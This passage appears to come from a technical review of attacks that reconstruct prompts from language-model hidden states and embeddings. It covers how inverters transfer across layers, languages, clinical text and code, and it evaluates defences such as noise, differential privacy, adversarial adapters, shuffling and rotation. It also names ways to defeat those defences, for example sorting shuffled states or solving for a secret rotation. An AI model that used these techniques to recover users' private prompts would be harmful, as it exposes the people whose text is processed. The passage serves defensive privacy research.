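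With a single pair, Chen and colleagues' attack reached a ROUGE-L of about 10, barely above the score for random embeddings, though they describe it as partly successful. With 30 pairs, the score passed 20.

ALGEN's results are encouraging for aligning hidden states, but last-token states may be harder to align usefully. FLAN-T5's embeddings average the vectors at all token positions, so every word contributes directly, whereas earlier words contribute to a last-token state only through attention. Chen and colleagues found that the linear map was rather accurate and that the decoder was probably the main limit on their scores. With hidden states, the map's errors could matter more.

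### From one layer to another

Dong and colleagues assume that an attacker knows which layer the states come from. An attacker who didn't know might use an inverter built for the wrong layer.

Rep2Text and UAV use a separate adapter for each layer, so their layer comparisons show how well an inverter works on the layer it was trained on, not whether it transfers to other layers. An adapter trained on layer 10 may do much worse on layer 15, even if both layers are easy to invert with their own adapters.

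The structure of the residual stream suggests that an inverter trained on one layer should transfer best to neighbouring layers. The state after layer 11 is the state after layer 10 plus two updates, so the two may be similar inputs for an inverter. More updates separate layer 10 from layer 25, and the magnitude of the states usually changes too.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* notes that the direct readers LatentQA and Activation Oracles can handle states from various layers. This shows transfer to a layer only if the reader wasn't trained on it.

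Rep2Text's six existing adapters for Llama 3.1 8B would be enough for a first test of transfer between layers. Running each adapter on the states from all six layers would give 36 combinations without new training, and would show how quickly scores fall as the tested layer gets farther from the one the adapter was trained on. Fitting a linear map between layers would then show whether a simple correction restores the scores.

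### From one language to another

Published tests of inverters across languages appear to cover only sentence embeddings. Chen and colleagues trained ALGEN decoders in English, French, German and Spanish and tested each on embeddings of texts in all four languages.

With T5 as the target model, ROUGE-L was 29 when both the decoder and the text were English, and 31 when both were French. When one was English and the other French, the scores were 13 and 9. Some of this drop occurs because ROUGE-L measures word overlap, so a correct translation can score poorly. For example, the English decoder produced "a chemical compound composed of carbon" from the embedding of the French phrase "un composé organique qui ne contient que du carbone". The output conveys much of the meaning but shares no complete words with the original.

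Translating the outputs into the language of the original text raised the two scores by about three points each, but they were still at most about half the scores within one language. Translation itself changes some wording, so even these scores probably understate how much of the meaning the decoder recovered. The French example also lost the details that the compound is organic and contains only carbon.

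Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LAGO*, tried to improve such transfer by using similarities between languages. They took a decoder trained on English and fitted a separate map for each of seven languages: English, German, French, Dutch, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. ALGEN would fit each map independently. LAGO links languages that are similar in vocabulary or grammar and limits how much their maps can differ:

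|W_i − W_j| ≤ ε for every entry, if languages i and j are linked

Linking similar languages, so that each could use its neighbours' examples, raised ROUGE-L by 10% to 20% over ALGEN with as few as ten examples per language. Both ways of measuring similarity worked. Sharing examples helps most when a language has very few of its own, and part of the gain may come from the larger pool of examples. All seven languages are European and use the Latin alphabet, so the results provide little evidence about Arabic or Chinese.

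Hidden-state inverters could behave differently, especially in the full-sequence setting. An English-trained inverter would have to recognise the states of French tokens that rarely or never appeared in its training data. T5-base's vocabulary also covers only English, German, French and Romanian, so an inverter built on it can't output Chinese characters even if it interprets the states correctly. Decoders such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 avoid that limit. Researchers could test inverters built on them by training on English passages and then inverting the states of a set of test passages translated into several languages.

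### From Wikipedia to clinical summaries

A modest change of subject matter makes reconstruction only somewhat worse. When Chen and colleagues trained ALGEN on general English web text and tested it on passages from a search-engine collection, ROUGE-L was 19% to 26% lower than when they trained it on that collection.

Moving from Wikipedia to medicine is a harder test. Zhao and colleagues trained both Rep2Text and Vec2Text on the last-token states of Wikipedia passages, then tested them on one-sentence summaries of 2,500 patient notes. Qwen2.5 32B wrote the summaries, each at most 25 tokens long. The table gives the scores on states from Mistral 7B. Vec2Text's scores are for its first guess, because 50 rounds of correction made its clinical scores slightly worse.

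| | Rep2Text, Wikipedia | Rep2Text, clinical | Vec2Text, Wikipedia | Vec2Text, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| BLEU | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Structure | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Entities | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Topic | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

Rep2Text lost accuracy but still produced recognisably clinical text, while Vec2Text mostly failed. For a summary describing a 35-year-old woman with heavy periods, fatigue and dark spots on her hands and neck, Vec2Text's first guess began "He was born in New York City", like a Wikipedia biography. The corrected version described a rare condition and repeated "a swollen thigh" several times. Results were similar with hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B, where token F1 was 0.24 for Rep2Text and 0.12 for Vec2Text.

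Rep2Text's ROUGE-1 of 0.37 overstates how much it recovered about individual patients, because many clinical summaries have a similar form. For the woman in the example, the guess "A 40-year-old female with chest pain" would score 0.38 if hyphenated words count as separate words, even though the age and symptoms are wrong. An inverter trained on Wikipedia is unlikely to write such a sentence unless the hidden state indicates a medical text. The score is therefore good evidence that Rep2Text can recognise this kind of text, but weaker evidence that it can recover a diagnosis.

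The fall in entity ratings from 0.66 on Wikipedia to 0.48 on clinical text may understate the loss of exact details, because the judge model had more lenient instructions for clinical text. They told it to give high marks for an age within five years and to accept symptoms of the same category. The Wikipedia instructions had no such tolerances.

Zhao and colleagues attribute Rep2Text's advantage to aligning hidden states directly with the decoder's embeddings. They doubt that decoder size explains it, because size made little difference to Rep2Text on Wikipedia. But that comparison used familiar text, and even Rep2Text's smallest decoder is more than ten times as large as Vec2Text's T5-base.

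Rep2Text's advantage may come more from its frozen decoder, which kept everything it had learned about medical language in pretraining. Vec2Text trained its T5 model on Wikipedia for ten passes, which could have taught it to write biographies whatever the input. Testing Rep2Text with a tuned decoder on the clinical summaries would help separate these explanations. If tuning on Wikipedia made it much worse, the frozen decoder would be the likely reason for the advantage.

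### From ordinary prose to code

Code caused a more serious failure in the full-sequence setting. Dong and colleagues concluded that their inverter, trained on the general instructions in NoRobots, couldn't produce meaningful reconstructions of coding prompts. On Llama 3, its BLEU of 2.1 means that it reproduced almost no runs of words from the prompts, but its embedding similarity of 84 suggests that it still recovered the general subject.

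Dong and colleagues' search recovered long coding prompts almost completely from the same layer of Llama 3, so the hidden states contained nearly all the information needed. The trained inverter had not learned to reconstruct text from states of this kind.

Dong and colleagues' results support the claim that inverters do much worse when their training texts cover the target text's tokens poorly. They don't support the paper's stronger conclusion that the training texts must cover all of those tokens, because the inverter for Llama 3.3 70B recovered much more of the coding prompts after training on the same collection.

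More code in the training set would probably help, but T5's standard vocabulary has no entry for curly brackets, which many programming languages use constantly. The builder would also have to add the missing symbols or choose a decoder that already has them.

An inverter trained further on new material alone may get worse at what it learned first. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* describes training a version of UAV that had learned classification and gist questions to answer factual ones. Training only on the factual questions raised its BERTScore on them from 0.143 to 0.366, but lowered its score on the original questions from 0.314 to 0.195. Training on both together gave 0.361 on the factual questions and kept the score on the original ones at 0.314. Further training on code alone might likewise make an inverter worse at prose, so mixing the two would be safer.

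## Tests of defences and what they cost

A defence against inversion either changes the hidden states before an outsider receives them or limits which states the outsider gets. It has to hide the text and keep the target model useful, but most published defences do only one.

### Who receives the hidden states

Hidden states most often leave a user's control when a device and a server each run part of a model, which *What Does the Server See?* (2026) calls split inference. In *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026), the device also runs the last layers, so the server never handles tokens or embeddings, but it still receives a hidden state for every position. Researchers usually assume that the server's owner knows all the weights.

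Volunteers can also run a model together by pooling their graphics cards over the internet with PETALS, which gives each machine a block of consecutive layers. Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, assume that the user's machine runs the first block and that one later participant secretly records the incoming states. That participant knows every weight if the model is public, but only the public weights and the LoRA matrices for their own block if the user has added private ones. Their search recovered 88% of tokens from the states after 60 of the 80 layers of Llama 65B, and 85% from a version with private LoRA matrices.

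The third kind of observer is an outside auditor who monitors hidden states for signs of false answers or harmful requests. Dong and colleagues assume that the auditor doesn't have the weights but knows the layer and can collect states for their own texts, which is enough to train an inverter. Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, considered weaker observers, the weakest of which had few queries and no extra data, and still recovered over 90% of the text in most settings.

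An auditor whose monitor needs only the last token's state could receive that state alone. The results on single-state inversion suggest that this would expose much less text without degrading the model. This defence wouldn't work for a split model, because attention in the later layers needs the states of all positions.

### Rounding, deleting and adding noise

Dong and colleagues tested four simple defences on the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, using counselling questions and their T5-base inverter. They measured the model's usefulness by its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The undefended model scored 0.65, and random guessing would score about 0.25.

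**Quantisation** stores numbers with fewer bits. Dong and colleagues quantised the model's weights, which changes the hidden states only indirectly. Using 4-bit weights gave almost no protection. The inverter's token F1 fell from 88.8 to 88.6, and the model's MMLU score fell from 0.65 to 0.62.

Qu and colleagues rounded the hidden states each time one participant passed them to the next. They measured the damage to the model's performance by perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

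| States | Tokens recovered | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| not rounded | 88% | 4.8 |
| 8-bit | 79% | 10.2 |
| 4-bit | 29% | 28.3 |

Rounding to 4 bits greatly reduced recovery, but it also ruined the generated text. The attack could probably do better than 29%. Rounding is predictable, so a search that rounded its candidates' states the same way could again look for an exact match. Qu and colleagues don't describe such a search.

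**Dropout** sets each number in a state to zero with probability p and multiplies the others by 1/(1 − p) to keep the average the same. With p = 0.5, the state (2, −1, 4, 3) might become (4, 0, 0, 6). When Dong and colleagues set p to 0.7 or more, the model's MMLU score fell almost to the level of guessing, while the reconstructions kept an embedding similarity above 70 out of 100. Poor reconstructions can also score well on this measure, so the result isn't strong evidence of accurate recovery, but the defence had already made the model useless. Zhou and colleagues also warn that dropout doesn't guarantee privacy by itself.

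The **noisy input embeddings** defence adds Gaussian noise before the first layer. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 had almost no effect on the model or the inverter. At 0.01, the model's MMLU score fell below 0.4, but the inverter still did nearly as well as before. At 0.05, the inverter failed, but the MMLU score also fell to chance level.

Noise of 0.01 is probably a large disturbance for the model, because embedding entries are small too. Qu and colleagues put the entries' standard deviation at about 0.025 in the first Llama 7B.

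### Noise with a privacy guarantee

The fourth defence was differential privacy, which limits how much a released value can reveal about the text behind it. A random procedure M satisfies it with parameter ε if, for any two texts x and x′ and any possible set of outputs S:

P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(x′) ∈ S)

A smaller ε gives more privacy. Suppose an observer thinks a prompt is equally likely to mention Oslo or Bergen. If ε is 1, any output is at most 2.7 times as likely with one city as with the other, so an observer who sees the output can be at most 73% sure which city the prompt mentions. If ε is 5, the ratio can reach 148, and the observer can be up to 99.3% sure.

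The usual way to achieve this for a single number is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, whose average size is:

b = Δ / ε

Here Δ is the largest difference between the values that two texts could produce. Dong and colleagues print the ratio as ε/Δ, but their results fit the standard form, Δ/ε, since the model improves as ε grows. They clipped the hidden states to between −200 and 200, so Δ is 400. The average noise would be 400 at ε = 1, twice the largest value allowed, but is 0.08 at ε = 5,000.

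At ε = 5,000 the model lost little accuracy, but the inverter worked as well as before. As ε increased from low values, the inverter's performance recovered before the model's did, so no setting gave both a useful model and a private prompt.

An ε of 5,000 also guarantees nothing in practice, because it allows one text to be e^5000 times as likely as another, a number with more than 2,000 digits. The true ε is probably even higher, because the description suggests that the clipping applies separately to each of the 4,096 numbers in a state. If so, the guarantee covers only one of those numbers, and the values of ε add up across all of them. The experiment is therefore best read as a test of Laplace noise, and doesn't show how a meaningful level of differential privacy would perform.

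The noise did stop Dong and colleagues' search, Token Basis Selection, which recovered nothing meaningful even at the highest ε they tried. They suggest that removing some of the noise first might help. A defender who tested only this search would have wrongly concluded that the noise protected the text.

### What the next layers need

With all these defences, the layers after the split work from the same states as the inverter. Noise that stops the inverter from recovering "Oslo" will probably stop the next layer from using it too, and then the model can't answer a question about the museum's city. Dong and colleagues give this as the basic reason why protecting the states directly is so limited.

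Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, express the constraint in terms of mutual information. If A stands for the released states, x for the prompt and y for the next token, then:

I(A; y) ≤ I(A; x)

The states can't carry more information about the next token than about the prompt, but this inequality alone would allow them to carry much less information than the full prompt contains. With a vocabulary of 32,000, identifying one next token takes at most 15 bits, while a 32-token prompt can contain 479 bits.

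The practical limit is tighter because a reply has many tokens and can depend on any part of the prompt. If a user asks for a translation of the museum sentence, the reply has to contain "Oslo", "nine" and "Sunday". With a causal mask, the prompt's states don't change as the model generates the reply, so they must hold all the information from the prompt that the reply will need. If the server also runs the final layers, as in Noorbakhsh and colleagues' design, its owner can see the reply whatever the defence does to the prompt's states.

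Moving the split to a deeper layer reduces recovery only slightly, and the device would have to run many more layers. On medical texts with Llama 2 7B, Noorbakhsh and colleagues' attacker recovered 85% of tokens after layer 4 and 81% after layer 16. Qu and colleagues' search recovered 93% after 16 layers of Llama 65B and 87% after 64.

### Retraining the inverter

An inverter trained on undefended hidden states may fail on defended ones only because it wasn't trained on them. A fair test therefore requires retraining the inverter on defended states, as a real attacker could.

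Dong and colleagues do not report retraining their inverter on defended states. This hardly affects their main conclusion, because the original inverter succeeded when the defence left the model useful, and a retrained one would probably do at least as well. Omitting retraining matters much more when a study reports that a defence works.

Wan and colleagues reported such a success in 2024. Their defence applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a vector as a sum of waves of different frequencies. It then mixes neighbouring components in one randomly chosen group, drops the other groups and transforms the result back. At layer 30 of Llama 2 7B, this cut Embed Parrot's ROUGE-1 from about 0.66 to 0.16 and raised the model's perplexity from 5.4 to 9.1.

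Wan and colleagues don't report retraining Embed Parrot on the transformed states, and another of their results suggests that those states still contained much of the text. When they transformed the embeddings before the first layer, reconstruction fell to a ROUGE-1 of 0.09, but the model's perplexity rose only to 8.9. The model could hardly have predicted text that well unless the transformed embeddings, its only input, still identified many of the words. Wan and colleagues also saved the transformation for reuse, which would make it easier for an attacker to learn.

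Noorbakhsh and colleagues measured how retraining the inverter affects a defence. They trained small networks, called residual adapters, to defeat an inverter by adding a correction δ(h) to each hidden state. The inverter was trained alongside the adapters, and its accuracy fell to about 50%. A new inverter, trained from scratch on the same defended states, recovered more than 85% of the tokens.

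Their explanation is that adding a small correction usually destroys no information. If the correction is δ(h) = 0.5h, for example, the defended state is 1.5h, and dividing by 1.5 restores the original. More generally, the original can be recovered whenever the corrections to any two states differ by less than a fixed fraction of the distance between those states. A correction of −h would erase everything, but residual adapters normally make much smaller changes. The adapters had learned to make one inverter fail, but the states still contained the information needed to reconstruct the text.

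### A bottleneck trained against an inverter

Noorbakhsh and colleagues therefore replaced each state instead of adding to it. Their privacy adapters follow each of the first four layers on the device:

G(h) = LN(W_up · GELU(LN(W_down · h)))

For Llama 2 7B, W_down reduces the 4,096 numbers in a state to r numbers, where r is 256, 512 or 1,024. W_up expands them back to 4,096, so the server's layers need no changes. No skip path carries the original state around the bottleneck, so any information that W_down drops is lost.

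The adapters train against an inverter q, which estimates each token x_j from the released state A_j at the same position:

min over G, max over q: λ · E[Σ log q(x_j | A_j)] + (1 − λ) · L

L is the target model's next-token loss. The inverter tries to make the correct tokens more probable, while the adapters try to make them less probable without raising L too much. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The inverter takes three training steps for each step of the adapters. (The paper's combined formula has the opposite sign in the first term, but its training algorithm uses the sign shown here.)

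The theoretical guarantee comes from Fano's inequality, which links information to the chance of a correct guess. For any attack on a prompt drawn from |X| equally likely ones:

P(x̂ = x) ≤ (I(x; A) + 1) / log₂ |X|

For one token from a vocabulary of 32,000, the denominator is 15. If the hidden states carry 6.5 bits about that token, no attack can identify it more than half the time on average.

The theorem is sound, but it gives little assurance about the trained adapters:

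- It needs an upper limit on the information in the states. Training against an inverter supplies only a lower estimate.
- The width of the bottleneck does give an upper limit, but a useless one. Even at 16 bits each, 256 numbers can hold 4,096 bits, and a token needs only 15.
- Real prompts aren't equally likely. Many of the legal texts begin "The applicant was born in", which an attacker could guess without any states.

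Noorbakhsh and colleagues trained new attackers on the defended states, which makes their experiments more informative than the theorem. The table gives results for Llama 2 7B with r = 256, against a new classifier of the kind Luo and colleagues used. Each cell shows the share of tokens recovered, then the model's perplexity.

| λ | Airline reviews | Medical texts | Legal texts |
|---|---|---|---|
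| no defence | 92% / 34 | 89% / 26 | 97% / 8 |
| 0.1 | 92% / 38 | 84% / 34 | 93% / 9 |
| 0.5 | 63% / 90 | 54% / 60 | 54% / 12 |
| 0.9 | 39% / 96 | 35% / 83 | 35% / 31 |

The trade-off between recovery and perplexity depends strongly on the text. On legal texts, λ = 0.5 cuts recovery by 43 points and raises perplexity moderately, but higher values raise it much more. On airline reviews, most of the rise in perplexity has already happened at λ = 0.5, and λ = 0.9 cuts recovery by another 24 points with very little further increase. Noorbakhsh and colleagues generally recommend 0.5, but 0.9 looks like the better choice for airline reviews, if a perplexity above 90 is acceptable at all. They don't test the defended models on questions or other tasks, so it is hard to say how useful the models remain.

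The adapters add 5.6% to 8.4% to the response time, measured with a small computer as the client.

#### Comparison with noise and simple compression

Noorbakhsh and colleagues also compared the adapters with older defences. In the next table, the first row for the adapters shows the figures from that comparison. They label these figures as results against a new attacker, but the figures are identical to the scores of the inverter trained alongside the adapters. The last row instead uses the new attacker's scores from their main results.

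| Defence | Airline reviews | Medical texts | Legal texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% / 33 | 85% / 17 | 95% / 10 |
| Laplace noise, b = 0.1 | 65% / 75 | 61% / 32 | 86% / 17 |
| Laplace noise, b = 0.5 | 11% / 7,580 | 20% / 16,316 | 44% / 2,636 |
| Compression to 256 dimensions | 87% / 47 | 83% / 27 | 95% / 12 |
| Adapters, as published | 51% / 90 | 51% / 60 | 51% / 12 |
| Adapters, new attacker | 63% / 90 | 54% / 60 | 54% / 12 |

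By the new attacker's scores, the adapters have no clear advantage over mild Laplace noise on airline reviews, where they give about the same recovery and higher perplexity. On medical texts, they reduce recovery somewhat more but also raise perplexity more. On legal texts, they are clearly better on both measures. The undefended scores differ between the two sets of results, and each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences are weak evidence.

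The compression row uses principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the states vary most. It reduces the states to the same 256 dimensions as the adapters but barely affects recovery. The adapters therefore protect the text better because their training determines what to drop, not because they reduce the number of dimensions.

#### Which tokens the adapters hide

The paper's headline result is up to 35% less attack success, a figure that also appears in its analysis of sensitive tokens, which are all tokens except 118 common words and punctuation marks. With r = 512 and λ = 0.9, Noorbakhsh and colleagues report that an attacker recovers 54% to 58% of the sensitive tokens and 88% to 99% of the common ones. Overall recovery must fall between the rates for the two groups, but in the main results it was at most 45% at the same setting, so these figures can't describe the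 same runs.

The published examples support the claim that recovery of rare words suffers most. The attacker recovered neither the year nor the city from "The applicant was born in 1931 and lives in Milan". But the scoring can miss a leak. At a weaker setting, the attacker turned a question about "patients with Gangrene" into one about "individuals with gangrene", and the analysis counts the disease as protected because the reconstructed word lacks the capital letter.

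#### Attackers that the study left out

The main gap in these tests is that the attackers work token by token. The classifiers estimate each token from the state at its own position, without using neighbouring states or knowledge of which words fit together. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference* uses a similar classifier and describes the classifier's accuracy as a lower bound for this reason. The search by Qu and colleagues uses a language model to propose words, but it also works token by token. An inverter like Dong and colleagues' T5 model, retrained on the defended states, could combine weak evidence from several positions. Noorbakhsh and colleagues leave whole-sequence attackers to future work.

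The new classifiers also sometimes missed tokens that could be recovered. On airline reviews with r = 1,024 and λ = 0.9, the new classifier recovered 32% of the tokens, while the inverter from the adapters' own training recovered 50%. All the training texts were limited to 32 tokens. The adapters passed a harder test than most defences, but a stronger inverter may still recover much more of the text.

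### Secret shuffles and rotations

Another group of defences keeps all the information but puts it in a form that only the user can interpret, so the target model loses little or no accuracy.

*PermLLM* (2024) shuffles the numbers within hidden states and argues that nobody could guess the right order. Even 32 items have more than 10³⁵ possible orders, and a state has thousands of numbers. *CENTAUR* (2024) also uses shuffling and tests it against attacks that don't try to undo the shuffle. One attack recovered over 90% of the data from unshuffled intermediate results, but much less from shuffled ones. This test has the same weakness as one that uses an unretrained inverter, because the attacks were designed for unshuffled values.

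Shuffling a hidden state leaves its set of numbers unchanged, so an attacker with the model's weights can identify a token without guessing the order. The attacker computes the state for each candidate token, sorts its numbers and compares them with the sorted numbers in the observed state. *PermLLM* acknowledges that trying every input could work in theory, but treats it as exponentially hard. With a causal mask, however, the attacker can search one token at a time. Thomas and colleagues used this kind of matching in 2025 to recover prompts from shuffled states almost perfectly. *PermLLM* avoids this risk because it reveals the shuffled numbers to the user and not to the model's provider.

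Shuffling the order of the tokens doesn't hide the words either. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) attacks shuffled KV caches, the stores of attention keys and values that a model computes from its hidden states. The attacker uses a probe text of 2,048 tokens to learn how the system's secret settings work. The attack then recovered exactly the right tokens, though not their order, for all 602 test prompts. A language model put 29% of the tokens back in their correct positions. It did no better when it started from the true tokens, so the only remaining errors were in the order.

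*Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) applies a secret rotation to the whole state. The server runs a version of the model that works in the rotated coordinates, so its results are exact. The rotation prevents an attacker from looking up the nearest row of the embedding matrix. The paper argues that the attacker would first have to work out the rotation by aligning the model's weights, which is a much harder problem, but it offers no formal cryptographic guarantee.

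A rotation is reversible, so an inverter trained on rotated states should work well if the attacker can get enough of those states and their texts. An attacker who had the original weights and knew a few pages of the user's text could also calculate the rotation directly. Each token provides one pair of original and rotated states, and 4,096 independent pairs determine a 4,096-dimensional rotation. Changing the rotation often would make this much harder.

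*Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026) combines secret token substitution with transformed weights and added noise. It argues that searching through candidate inputs for matching hidden states would return a text very different from the original. That argument does not apply to an inverter trained on known texts and their disguised states.

Cascade, a system proposed by Thomas and colleagues, splits the tokens among several servers so that each handles only some positions. The state at a single position usually identifies its own token, so each server's owner may still learn the words at the positions that server handles. The protection depends on leaving large enough gaps between those positions and on the owners not pooling what they receive.

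### Fresh secrets and trusted hardware

A secret that changes with every request prevents an attacker from collecting many examples under the same disguise. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) does this with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the server's owner can't inspect. The environment stacks the hidden states of a batch as the rows of a matrix H and multiplies them by a new random matrix M. An ordinary graphics card then does the heavy multiplication by the model's weights W, and the trusted part reverses the mixing:

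M⁻¹ · ((M · H) · W) = H · W

With two states, for example, the graphics card might receive 2h₁ + 3h₂ and h₁ − h₂, but not h₁ or h₂ themselves. Attention scores and other steps that aren't simple matrix multiplications need separate treatment.

The researchers couldn't separate the mixed states when they combined strong mixing with extra rows that shield the real ones, even under conditions that favoured the attacker. They therefore didn't run a complete attack to reconstruct the text. They also didn't test an inverter trained on many freshly mixed batches, which might learn to extract some content without separating the states first.

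Dong and colleagues recommend protecting the whole model instead of one layer's states. Current server processors and graphics cards can run a model inside protected memory, so the server's owner can't read its states, but the user has to trust the hardware and its maker. Homomorphic encryption removes that need by computing on encrypted numbers, but it is much slower. Noorbakhsh and colleagues cite 14 minutes per token for a cryptographic system running Llama 7B, so a 100-token reply would take almost a day.
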